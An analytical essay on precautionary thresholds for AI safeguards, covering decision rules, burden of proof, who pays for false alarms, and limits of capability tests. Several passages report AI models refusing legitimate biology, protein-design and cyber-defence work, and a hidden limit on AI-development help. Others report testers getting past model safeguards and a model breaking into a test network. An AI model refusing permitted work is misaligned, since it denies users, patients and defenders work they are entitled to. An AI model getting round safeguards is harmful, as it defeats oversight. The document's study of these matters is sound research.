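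In the invented case, full safeguards cost $200 million, and a dangerous model without them causes an expected $10.2 billion of harm. Under maximin, the safeguards are the better choice because $200 million is the smaller of these two losses. They would remain the better choice even if the chance that the model is dangerous were one in a million, in which case they would prevent only $10,200 of expected harm.

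Maximin can also rule out a precaution that might not work. If the safeguards could fail completely, the worst outcome with them costs $10.4 billion, because the developer pays for them and the harm happens anyway. The worst outcome without them costs $10.2 billion, so under maximin the developer should not buy them. A related rule, minimax regret, compares each option with the best choice in hindsight. The developer's regret would be $200 million for buying useless safeguards and $10 billion for going without effective ones, so under this rule the developer should buy them. Supporters of precaution disagree about which of the two rules is precautionary.

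Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, defended maximin in 2006 for a limited set of cases. Drawing on John Rawls, he proposed four conditions:

1. Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
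4. The outcomes are realistic.

The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, so Gardiner's version does not recommend adopting a safeguard that may leave people facing the catastrophe. Hopster notes that the fourth condition has several names in the literature, including the "anti-paranoia requirement". It prevents policymakers from acting on an imagined disaster just because nobody can calculate its probability.

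Decisions about dangerous AI capabilities meet some of these conditions. The fourth holds when tests have shown that a model can do much of what the feared attack would require. The first holds for only some models. Testers can be confident that a small, weak model is harmless, but when a model is far more capable than its predecessors, any probability of catastrophe they estimate may be little more than a guess.

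The third condition is met in part. Thousands of deaths would be unacceptable, but a single developer cannot guarantee preventing them by withholding a model, since a competitor may release a similar one. A regulator with authority over every major developer could come closer to guaranteeing this.

The second condition usually fails. Withholding a capable model could mean giving up medical research and fixes for vulnerable software, which both the developer and the public care about. The condition might hold for a few weeks of extra testing, or for a filter that rarely blocks legitimate work.

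Most AI capability decisions therefore don't meet all four conditions. The decision most likely to meet them is whether to require a cheap safeguard of every developer, against a realistic threat whose probability nobody can estimate. Few people would oppose that anyway. Steel makes a similar complaint about Gardiner, arguing that the conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules give the same answer, and that they provide little guidance for harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and denies that any one decision rule or formula can capture precaution.

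### A count of alleged false alarms

Critics also predict that the principle will lead regulators to raise many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner tested this prediction in a chapter for the European Environment Agency, which updated their earlier review with Krayer von Krauss, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases of alleged excessive regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

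| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Public alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

In 1977 the US government required products containing the sweetener saccharin to carry a warning, because saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism did not seem to apply to people. The other three false alarms were American responses to a crop disease in 1971, to swine flu in 1976 and to food irradiation, which regulators were slow to permit.

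Of these cases, the swine flu vaccination campaign did the most harm. After an outbreak at an army base killed one soldier, President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole population. About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine. The campaign led to some deaths, and the expected epidemic never came. One member of the advisory committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but colleagues feared that distribution would take too long. Hansen and Tickner think that mass vaccination may still have been a reasonable decision given what scientists knew, since the virus resembled the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919.

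They conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is "misplaced". Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputes their count. He argues that their criteria label many uncertain risks as real. For example, he says they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately conservative assumptions as true values. If so, they used one precaution as evidence that another was justified. Some of their classifications do look doubtful. They list the flavour enhancer MSG as a real risk, though food regulators generally consider it safe in ordinary amounts.

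The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, there could be 36 false alarms instead of four. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but they remain confident that genuine false alarms are few.

A larger problem is that the 88 cases are ones somebody had complained about, mostly supplied by a few critics of regulation, rather than a sample of precautionary regulations. The review gives good reason to distrust the critics' lists, but it can't show what share of all precautionary measures were unnecessary.

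Even a reliable low figure would not prove that regulators had the balance right. In the earlier example, almost four in five alarms from the weaker test were false, and the developer was still right to act on all of them. A regulator that almost never raises a false alarm may be waiting too long. Hansen and Tickner suspect that regulators have concentrated on avoiding false alarms and have missed more hazards as a result.

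### Who must produce evidence, and how much

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reversing the burden of proof would not force companies to prove with certainty that their products are safe, though people often think it would. Who must provide the evidence is a separate question from how strong it has to be, and we have to settle both.

Suppose a regulator and a developer have the same complete evidence and agree that a model needs stronger safeguards if its chance of being dangerous exceeds 2%. They would release a model with a 1% chance as it is and add safeguards to one with a 5% chance, whoever has the burden of proof. The burden matters when evidence is missing. An untested model would be released if the regulator had to show that it was dangerous, but not if the developer had to show that it was safe.

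European law contains several arrangements:

| | What the company must provide | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Products that need no approval or registration | Often nothing in advance | The authorities, to restrict the product |
| Chemicals under the EU's registration rule | Safety data | The authorities, to restrict the chemical |
| Medicines, pesticides and food additives | Safety data | The company, to obtain approval |

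REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, has a registration rule titled "No data, no market". With some exceptions, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety information. Registration does not mean that the substance has been found safe. The authorities generally still have to show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict it, although some especially hazardous substances need prior authorisation. The EU has therefore moved the burden of producing data to companies without always requiring them to prove safety.

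The European Commission supports prior approval for some products, but it doesn't want to reverse the burden of proof as a general rule. In 2007, the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposed sharing the burden. Those who want to restrict an activity would first offer some evidence of serious danger, and the company would then have to provide information about it. Under this approach, the makers of a spelling checker wouldn't have to test it for biological weapons capabilities. A regulator might require the tests only when a model resembles one that has already shown dangerous abilities.

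Under a voluntary safety framework, the developer both produces the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. The developer can promise to treat a model as dangerous until it has shown otherwise, but it only has to convince itself. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would protect the public more reliably if someone outside the company judged the evidence.

### Why the default affects research

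A developer usually knows more about its model than a regulator does, and can study it more cheaply. But the developer may prefer not to look for dangers if the model counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. Presuming the model unsafe until shown otherwise gives the developer a reason to do the research.

Suppose that a safety test costs $20 million and that stronger safeguards would cost the developer $100 million. If the developer can release the model without testing, the test saves it nothing and may give an unfavorable result. If it must use the safeguards until the model passes, a pass saves $100 million, so the test is worth buying when the chance of passing is above one in five. A developer that expects a lower chance would skip the test and keep the safeguards, which is good for the public because the model is one the developer expects to fail.

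The EU's earlier chemicals law shows how putting the burden of proof on public authorities can discourage testing. Before REACH, companies had to test new chemicals but could keep selling about 100,000 that had been on the market before September 1981. Public authorities were responsible for assessing these older chemicals but completed very few assessments. Companies had little reason to study an old chemical, and some reason to avoid replacing it with a new one that would need tests.

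Finkel gave a related argument for cautious defaults in his appendix to the 1994 National Academies report. He judged, without giving spending figures, that research into whether risks are smaller than the standard models suggest got much more money and attention than research into whether they are larger. Many scientists studied thresholds below which a chemical might be harmless, for instance, but fewer studied whether chemicals might be more dangerous in combination. A regulator that starts with a high estimate can therefore expect researchers to find out if it is too high, whereas an estimate that is too low may never be corrected.

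The imbalance may be smaller in cybersecurity than in biology. Customers want capable models, so developers have a commercial reason to publish high programming scores, which also suggest that a model may be good at hacking. They have no such reason to show that a model can help someone make a pathogen. Requiring evidence by default would therefore add more in biology than in cybersecurity.

The incentive works only if the regulator accepts good evidence. Finkel conceded that conservatism can stifle research if companies think the agency isn't interested in findings that reduce the estimated risk. When EPA kept its goal for chloroform at zero after accepting that the science pointed to a threshold, it gave other companies less reason to pay for similar studies.

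### Objections to placing the burden on developers

A developer can show that a model has a dangerous ability by demonstrating it once, but no number of failed attempts proves that the ability is absent. Regulators can instead ask the developer to show, at a stated level of confidence, that the model's success rate is below some limit. A developer can meet that standard with enough failed attempts.

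The answer is weaker when developers cannot reach the required level. Hansen and Tickner report that the International Agency for Research on Cancer wanted "strong evidence" before it would classify a substance as probably not causing cancer in humans, and that it had put only one substance in that category. Tests for AI models may be too weak to meet a strict standard, in which case developers cannot rule out the danger however hard they try. A regulator should check that some harmless model could pass. If none could, the rule in practice requires safeguards on every model, and the regulator should defend it as such a requirement.

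**Developers can select the evidence.** A developer that pays for the tests can choose easy ones, or repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of missing the danger each time it is run on a dangerous model, and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one pass in five runs is 67%. A developer that reports only the pass will seem to have met its burden of proof.

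Regulators can require developers to register tests in advance and publish every result, so that everyone sees the failures as well as the passes. They can also have independent testers repeat the most important tests. Somebody has to check what companies submit, because even under REACH, the agency in charge has found important information missing from many of the registrations it examined. Leaving the burden of proof with the regulator would not remove the problem, because companies can also pay for evidence that casts doubt on a danger. Hansen and Tickner describe companies that recruited reputable scientists to dispute hazards, whether or not the hazards were real.

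**The cost falls hardest on small firms.** A $20 million test is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. A strict rule could leave the market to a few large developers, even if the small firms' models are harmless.

REACH reduces this burden by requiring less data for smaller quantities, having companies that register the same substance share data, and charging small firms lower fees. AI regulators could let firms start with a cheap screening test, or use public money to pay for shared tests. Copying the quantity rule would be riskier, because a company that makes only a few tonnes of a chemical can expose a limited number of people to it, while a small firm can release a model that millions of people copy within days. Exemptions for small AI firms should therefore depend on the model's capabilities, and a small firm with a very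 capable model may need help paying for tests more than an exemption.

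## Whether it matters that the developer pays

The *F*/(*F* + *M*) rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them. Many people would object that the developer's losses should count for less than the public's, since the developer chose to take the risk. If so, the developer should add safeguards at a lower probability of danger than the rule gives.

This objection combines a moral claim, that whoever creates a risk should bear the burden of mistakes about it, with a factual claim, that the developer bears the burden of false alarms. The moral claim is easier to defend than the factual one.

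### The argument for protecting the public first

In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) applied two concepts from factory inspection, producer's risk and consumer's risk, to dangerous technologies. She argued that when nobody knows whether a technology is safe, society should normally prefer the error that hurts the industry to the one that hurts the public.

She thought that most risk assessors leaned the other way, partly out of scientific habit. Researchers want strong evidence before they accept a new effect, as criminal courts do before they convict. But courts protect the accused because a wrongful conviction harms that person more than a wrongful acquittal harms society. With a dangerous technology, the public is more vulnerable than the company, because people may lose their lives while the company stands to lose money.

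One of Shrader-Frechette's examples is a 1987 proposal by the US Environmental Protection Agency to limit fumes from the coke ovens of steel mills. Analysts working for the steel industry replied that the rule would weaken steelmakers and that, even by the agency's upper estimate, the fumes would cause only one extra cancer for every thousand people living nearby. She answered that the government usually regulated risks above one in a million, and that the analysts had given no ethical reason for letting the neighbours die to save the steelmakers money.

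The philosopher Carl Cranor took a similar view of toxic chemicals in *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993). He argued that regulators who wait for proof that meets research scientists' standards leave people exposed in the meantime, and that losing one's health is usually worse than paying more for a product.

Put in order, the argument runs:

1. The people at risk have not agreed to it.
2. They gain less from the technology than its producers do.
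3. They know less about the danger and have less money to protect themselves.
4. Nobody can compensate them if they die.
5. The producer profits from the risk and controls it.
6. When the evidence leaves room for doubt, an error at the producer's expense is therefore preferable.

Shrader-Frechette meant this as a presumption. Someone can overturn it by showing that the benefits in a particular case are large enough, but the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to spare the industry.

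### Objections to the premises

Shrader-Frechette compares dangerous technologies with medical experiments, which need each subject's free and informed consent. She adds that experts who override a cautious public can't claim to do so for its own good, since they are offering it less protection than it wants. But a developer cannot ask everyone a misused model might hurt, and nobody asks patients whether they agree to wait longer for a cure. If each person affected had a veto, neither release nor restriction could go ahead. An elected government can give a kind of consent on everyone's behalf, so the consent premise is a reason to let a regulator choose the threshold, but not a reason to prefer any particular threshold.

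The claim that the public gains less fits a steel mill whose neighbours buy little steel. It fits a general-purpose AI model less well, because Shrader-Frechette counts a technology's users among those who get most of the benefits, and the model's users are a large part of the public. The claim is still true of people who never use the model but would suffer from an engineered epidemic.

Her evidence that the public knows less is a case from Michigan, where a toxic chemical called PBB accidentally got into cattle feed and nine million people ate contaminated meat. There was strong evidence of contamination by September 1973, but the large Detroit newspapers did not investigate for four years. Whenever local reporters checked a farmer's story, officials told them it was false.

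Secrecy of this kind is a good reason to make developers publish their test results and let outsiders repeat the tests. It is a weaker reason for a lower threshold, because the model would be just as dangerous if the public knew everything the developer knew.

Death is the clearest example of what the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called an incompensable harm. But a patient who dies because a useful model was unavailable can't be compensated either. And if *M* already includes the full weight of deaths from a missed hazard, lowering the threshold because deaths are so bad would count them twice. The premise does show that lawsuits can't replace safeguards. Shrader-Frechette complained that American law capped what nuclear companies would owe after an accident. Bankruptcy would cap what an AI developer could pay, and few companies could cover the $510 billion disaster in the earlier invented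 case.

The developer profits from the risk and controls it, which seems a good reason to make it pay for caution. But it doesn't follow that the cost should be higher. A factory owner ought to pay for the factory's sprinklers, but the number of sprinklers should depend on the danger of fire.

Shrader-Frechette also argues that protecting people from harm matters more than providing them with benefits, which would lower the threshold itself. On this view, a developer that releases a dangerous model does something worse than one that withholds a useful model, even if the same number of people die. Many philosophers accept some version of this distinction, though most versions are about harm that a person does directly. A developer whose model helps a terrorist has contributed to a harm that someone else chose to cause, so releasing the model falls somewhere between killing and failing to save.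 To be consistent, anyone who relies on the distinction must give less weight to every benefit that caution delays, including the patient's cure and not only the developer's profits.

She also expected the objection that too much caution would damage the economy. She answered that this treats some people as a means to other people's prosperity, and compared it to the claim that abolishing slavery would ruin the South. Her answer is strong when one side stands to lose lives and the other money, but much weaker when both errors can kill, because any choice then sacrifices someone. Sven Ove Hansson, another philosopher of risk, made a related complaint in *Economic (ir)rationality in risk analysis* (2006) that risk analysts depart from the standards of mainstream economics by adding together the risks and benefits of different people. The *F*/(*F* + *M*) rule does this too, so anyone using it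 should look at who makes up each total.

### What the developer pays

Safeguards use a developer's computing power, cause delays and reduce its sales. Anthropic has published figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| | Extra computing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
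| First version, published January 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Latest version, measured December 2025 | About 1% | 0.05% of queries |

The figures for the first version come from a test on 5,000 conversations in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), so the extra refusals amounted to about 19. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the newer system uses so much less compute. A simple program reads signals that the model has already computed while writing its answer, which takes almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that needs more compute and decides what to block. Only about one in 110 of these flagged exchanges ends in a refusal.

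Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% to 0.05%. This overstates the new design's improvement, because the version of the old design that Cunningham and colleagues used for comparison refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Measured against that version, the new design cut refusals by about a third. It was also harder to get around and needed less computing.

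These classifiers cover a narrow range of dangers. In September 2026, OpenAI added broader monitoring to GPT-6 Astra that checks for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses tools such as a web browser. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but gives no number. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring takes about 20% of computing power, which suggests that broad safeguards can still require roughly as much as Anthropic's first classifiers did.

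Caution also caused delays. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks in August, and held back certain larger training runs until it had set stricter security requirements. It restarted the biggest of these on August 28 and released Astra on September 3. Astra turned out to need the stronger safeguards, but a false alarm could have caused the same delay.

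Some costs are hard for outsiders to see. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it used more than 100 security controls to protect the model against theft. Customers would rarely notice most of them, so the developer probably pays a larger share of the cost for this kind of safeguard than for any other.

Even when the developer pays for caution, it can pass on part of the cost through higher prices. Anthropic acknowledged that the 23.7% overhead made its models more expensive to use. How much of the cost customers bear depends on how easily they can switch to a competitor.

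### Users whose work the safeguards block

An average refusal rate of 0.05% can still be a serious problem for some users, because refusals don't fall evenly. If one query in a thousand came from a working biologist and the classifiers blocked half of those, the overall rate would be 0.05%. The biologists would find the model useless for much of their work, while most other users would notice nothing.

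When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a weaker model. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* collected complaints from July, including one from Derya Unutmaz, a doctor who had asked for the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, so Anthropic may also have lost sales.

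Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company released the model with very broad classifiers. Anthropic judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and its classifiers could not yet separate dangerous questions from harmless ones precisely enough. It could have delayed the release for weeks or months while it improved them, but it wanted people in other fields to be able to use the model straight away. A delay would have cost Anthropic sales and made every user wait, whereas the broad classifiers put most of the burden on people with questions about biology.

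That may well have been the cheaper option overall, because a blocked user still got an answer from the weaker model. But the company that made the choice also saved the most by it.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and reduced the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. People could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

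Evidence from before Fable 5 suggests that companies differ greatly in how often their models refuse legitimate work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design, in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on different targets. In one set, the task was to design a molecule that sticks to the target, which was a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium or a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95%, depending on the model.

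The odds of refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others, with a range of 6 to 78 after adjusting for the similarity of answers from the same model. Weidener and colleagues also tried 15 requests that any safe model should refuse. Anthropic's models refused them all, but so did xAI's Grok 4.20, which refused far less often in the main test. Grok was the best of the 19 models at refusing the riskiest requests while answering the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at this than earlier versions of Opus and refused no more of the risky requests, so at least some of the refusals did not improve safety.

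The researchers work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and wrote even the riskiest requests in their main test as legitimate research. Someone more worried about biological weapons might therefore think it was correct to refuse many of those requests. The researchers also point out that when scientists let a model run a whole project, one refusal can stop it. If a project has ten steps and the model has a 5% chance of refusing at each, it will finish only about 60% of the time.

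Nobody can count these false alarms exactly, because a legitimate scientist and a would-be poisoner may ask many of the same questions, and the developer often never learns who was asking. In September 2026, the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reported that Anthropic had cut off researchers without knowing whether they meant any harm.

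Developers can reduce the burden by checking who the user is. In early 2026, OpenAI began sending suspicious hacking requests from its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that the company sometimes flags legitimate work, and says users can regain access by proving their identity. Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists. Honest users then have to do some paperwork, which is usually less of a burden than losing the model, though not for a student or amateur who has no institution to vouch for them.

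### Defenders of computer systems, patients and rivals

Some of the people harmed by a false alarm never use the model. For example, if a hospital's security staff can't get the model's help responding to an attack, patients' records may leak.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which teams of American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to help harden a system, which means closing off ways to break in. They refused no requests about reading activity logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with hacking.

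Telling the model that the work had permission made it refuse more often. The refusal rate was 21.8% when students mentioned permission and 11.6% when they didn't, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from those requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%.

The three models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also counted vague answers as refusals. But safeguards can still hinder defenders. OpenAI warned in September 2026 that Astra's safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including the defence of computer systems, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced security abilities. Attackers can meanwhile choose a model with no safeguards. If a filter stops more defenders than attackers, what is counted as a cost to the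 developer could be a second hazard to the public.

The loss to patients is harder to measure and may be much larger. If a new drug would save 12,000 lives a year, each month of delay means 1,000 more deaths. Nobody knows how often a blocked model causes such a delay, and scientists can usually use a weaker model or their own skills instead. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* (June 2026), an anonymous biologist feared that rules based on Fable 5's first safeguards would hold back new treatments for decades. No government had adopted such rules, and Anthropic relaxed the safeguards two months later. Still, harm to patients should count, and they did no more to create the risk than the victims of an attack would.

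Smaller competitors can lose too, and sometimes the developer gains from their loss. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also limited the model's help with developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic defended the limit as a way to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, but then apologised and agreed to make it visible. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses, and that hiding the limit let it aim more narrowly and release the model sooner.

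Jeremy Howard, who founded the AI research group fast.ai, objected that such a limit widens the gap between Anthropic and independent researchers, because the company's own staff work without it. Silicon Canals reported his criticism along with others' suspicion that the company was using safety to hold back competitors. There seem to be no figures for the losses the limit caused. Still, the case shows that a developer can design a safeguard whose false alarms hurt its rivals, and outsiders should look harder at the evidence for such safeguards.

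### When a false alarm costs patients

The moral argument changes when the producer is clearly not the main loser, as in drug approval. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrongly rejects a drug, the company loses its investment and patients lose a treatment. Patients are also harmed when the FDA wrongly approves a drug, because they take something that doesn't work and may have side effects.

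A conventional drug trial allows a 2.5% chance of approving a useless drug and roughly a 20% chance of rejecting a useful one. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that drug testers borrowed such figures from other industries, mainly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product rarely kills anyone. They worked out what the figures should be for each disease:

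1. They gave each error a cost in health, not money, based on how much death and disability the disease causes in the United States. They included the patients in the trial as well as those who would later take the drug or go without it.
2. They assigned a probability, before the trial, that the drug works.
3. They calculated which size of trial and which pass mark would give the lowest expected cost.

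*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) later revised some of the results. The figures below for the two cancers come from that paper, and those for cirrhosis and heart disease from the earlier one.

| Disease | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9% to 27.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Heart disease caused by high blood pressure | 8.1% |
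| Prostate cancer | 1.2% to 1.5% |

(They call approving a useless drug a type I error. Shrader-Frechette uses the same name for rejecting a safe technology, which is the opposite mistake.)

The usual 2.5% is therefore about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. Patients with advanced pancreatic cancer are likely to die soon without a new treatment, so they lose little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing a good one. If missing a good drug is nine times as bad for them as trying a useless one, the *F*/(*F* + *M*) rule justifies withholding a drug only when there is more than a 90% chance that it is useless.

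The exact percentages depend on the costs and probabilities the researchers chose, and a regulator could reasonably choose others. The FDA still favors fixed error rates. In January 2026 it published guidance on trials that use this kind of probability calculation, and the first approach it proposed was to match the conventional error rate, according to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

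One explanation is that regulators get more blame for approving a bad drug than for keeping a good one off the market. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, argues that newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". AI safeguards have the same problem to some extent. A user can post a screenshot when a model refuses a harmless question about caterpillars, but there is no such evidence of a treatment that scientists failed to discover.

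The comparison doesn't justify accepting a 25% chance of releasing a dangerous model. A dying patient who tries an unproven drug takes the risk for a possible benefit to herself, and she can refuse. When a developer releases a model with strong biological skills, some people benefit and others, who couldn't refuse, may die in an epidemic. Consent matters here, as Shrader-Frechette said. But patients haven't consented to false alarms either, and a rule that treats false alarms only as a cost to industry ignores those patients' lives.

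### How much the threshold should move

In the earlier invented case, *F* was $200 million, *M* was $10 billion, and the threshold was about 2%. Suppose the developer bears $50 million of the cost of a false alarm, and users, patients, defenders and competitors bear the other $150 million.

| How the losses from a false alarm count | *F* | Threshold for acting |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | $200 million | 2.0% |
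| The developer's at half weight | $175 million | 1.7% |
| The developer's not at all | $150 million | 1.5% |
| Only the developer's | $50 million | 0.5% |

Counting a developer's dollar half as much as anyone else's lowers the threshold only slightly. Ignoring the developer's losses completely lowers it only to 1.5%. Wrongly assuming that the developer pays for everything has a much larger effect, cutting the threshold to a quarter.

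For a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous, stronger safeguards would prevent an expected $102 million of harm and cost $200 million, of which $150 million falls on people other than the developer. A regulator who saw only the developer's $50 million would consider the safeguards a bargain and require them. The safeguards aren't worth their cost on any of the other three lines in the table.

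Giving extra weight to the public's losses doesn't change this. If a dollar lost by the public counted double, *M* would double, but so would the $150 million lost by users, patients and others. The threshold would be 1.7%, the same as when the developer's dollar counts half. Lowering it to 1% would require halving the weight of everything lost through caution, including what patients lose. Shrader-Frechette's distinction between doing harm and failing to help might justify that, but the fact that the developer bears some of the loss doesn't justify it on its own.

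The moral argument is stronger when the developer bears most of the cost. If it paid $190 million of the $200 million, giving its losses half weight would lower the threshold to about 1%, and ignoring them would lower it to 0.1%. Developers probably do bear most of the cost of security against theft and of monitoring that rarely interrupts anyone, but they don't bear most of the cost of broad filters on biology or hacking.

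Who pays also affects what a self-interested developer will do. Suppose it expects to lose $1 billion, through lawsuits and departing customers, if it releases a dangerous model without stronger safeguards. It would weigh that loss against its own $50 million cost and add the safeguards only if the chance of danger exceeded 5%, which is too high a threshold. If a court could make it pay for the whole $10.2 billion of expected harm, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, which is too low because the developer would still ignore the $150 million that its false alarms cost other people. Making developers liable for disasters but not for wrongful refusals could therefore produce too much caution.

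A developer that ought to pay for caution can choose safeguards that are expensive for itself but impose little cost on everyone else. In the invented case, it might spend another $30 million on more precise classifiers and on staff to review users' complaints. If that reduced other people's losses from $150 million to $60 million, a false alarm would cost $140 million in total instead of $200 million. The lower cost would reduce the threshold to about 1.4%, even with every dollar counted equally.

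## Why capability tests can understate or overstate a model

To apply a threshold of 2%, or 1.4%, a developer has to estimate the chance that its model is dangerous, and much of its evidence comes from capability tests. These tests can understate what the model is able to do, but they can also overstate how useful it would be to an attacker, because they leave out many of the obstacles an attacker would face.

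### What a failed attempt shows

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can break into that network. A model that fails to break in may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time.

Part of the doubt is statistical, as it was with the small rat studies. After 50 independent failures, a model's true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who can try 50 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

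If all 50 attempts use the same flawed instructions, they may all fail for the same reason, and the testers have learned little more than they would have from one attempt. Even if the attempts are independent, the 6% limit applies only to repeats of the same test, and there is more uncertainty about what would happen under different conditions.

For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a hacking test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the most protected part of the network in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

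If AISI had stopped every attempt after five hours, it would have recorded no successes in 12 attempts, which gives an upper limit of 22% on the success rate. With more time, the model succeeded on every attempt. Running more five-hour attempts would have measured the five-hour success rate more precisely without showing what the model could do in a day.

### Elicitation gaps

An elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get out of a model and what someone else could get out of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report AI capabilities, credits the testing organisation Apollo Research with observing that models often fail without tools but succeed with a better set-up. It argues that a paper that reports a model's ability without describing the set-up has only shown how one testing configuration performed.

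A test's set-up includes how much time and money the model can use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the earlier GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A one-day limit would have cut off at least half of the earlier model's successful attempts.

AISI's own results may also be too low. It noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling its findings "a conservative estimate" and "a floor, not a ceiling". Safety engineers would call that estimate optimistic, because they use "conservative" for estimates that err towards overstating danger.

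Developers can narrow the gap between a model's test score and its actual ability by giving it more attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what eight developers reported about their methods, mentions weapons tests scored by whether any of five attempts succeeded. Under that rule, a model with a 10% success rate on each attempt would score 41%. That figure is right if an attacker can tell which of the five answers is correct, but it overstates the danger if the attacker can't, because five answers would then be no more useful than one.

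A developer cannot try everything that outsiders will think of. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) proposes that developers publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions, so that others know what nobody has tried. It also describes the elicitation gap as the best argument for restricting access to a model, since a developer that can't put an upper limit on what others will achieve with the model has reason to be cautious.

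### Refusals that look like inability

A test that counts completed tasks treats a refusal as a failure. Suppose a model can complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses 40% of requests, spread evenly across the tasks it can and can't complete. It will score 36. If the developer's threshold is 60, the model will appear far below it.

Refusal rates also differ widely between models, as Weidener and colleagues found for protein design. A biology test of the released versions could therefore rank models by their willingness to answer.

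An attacker may be able to get round a model's refusals. According to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The safeguards were improving, though, and the time AISI's experts needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations.

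Testers can keep refusals from hiding a model's capabilities by using a version without refusals, as AISI did for Zero Energy. The result then describes the model without its safeguards, so the developer needs a separate test to measure how much the safeguards reduce the danger.

### Tools that arrive after the test

A model can become more dangerous after release without changing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that better supporting software or new methods of attack may require stronger safeguards even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

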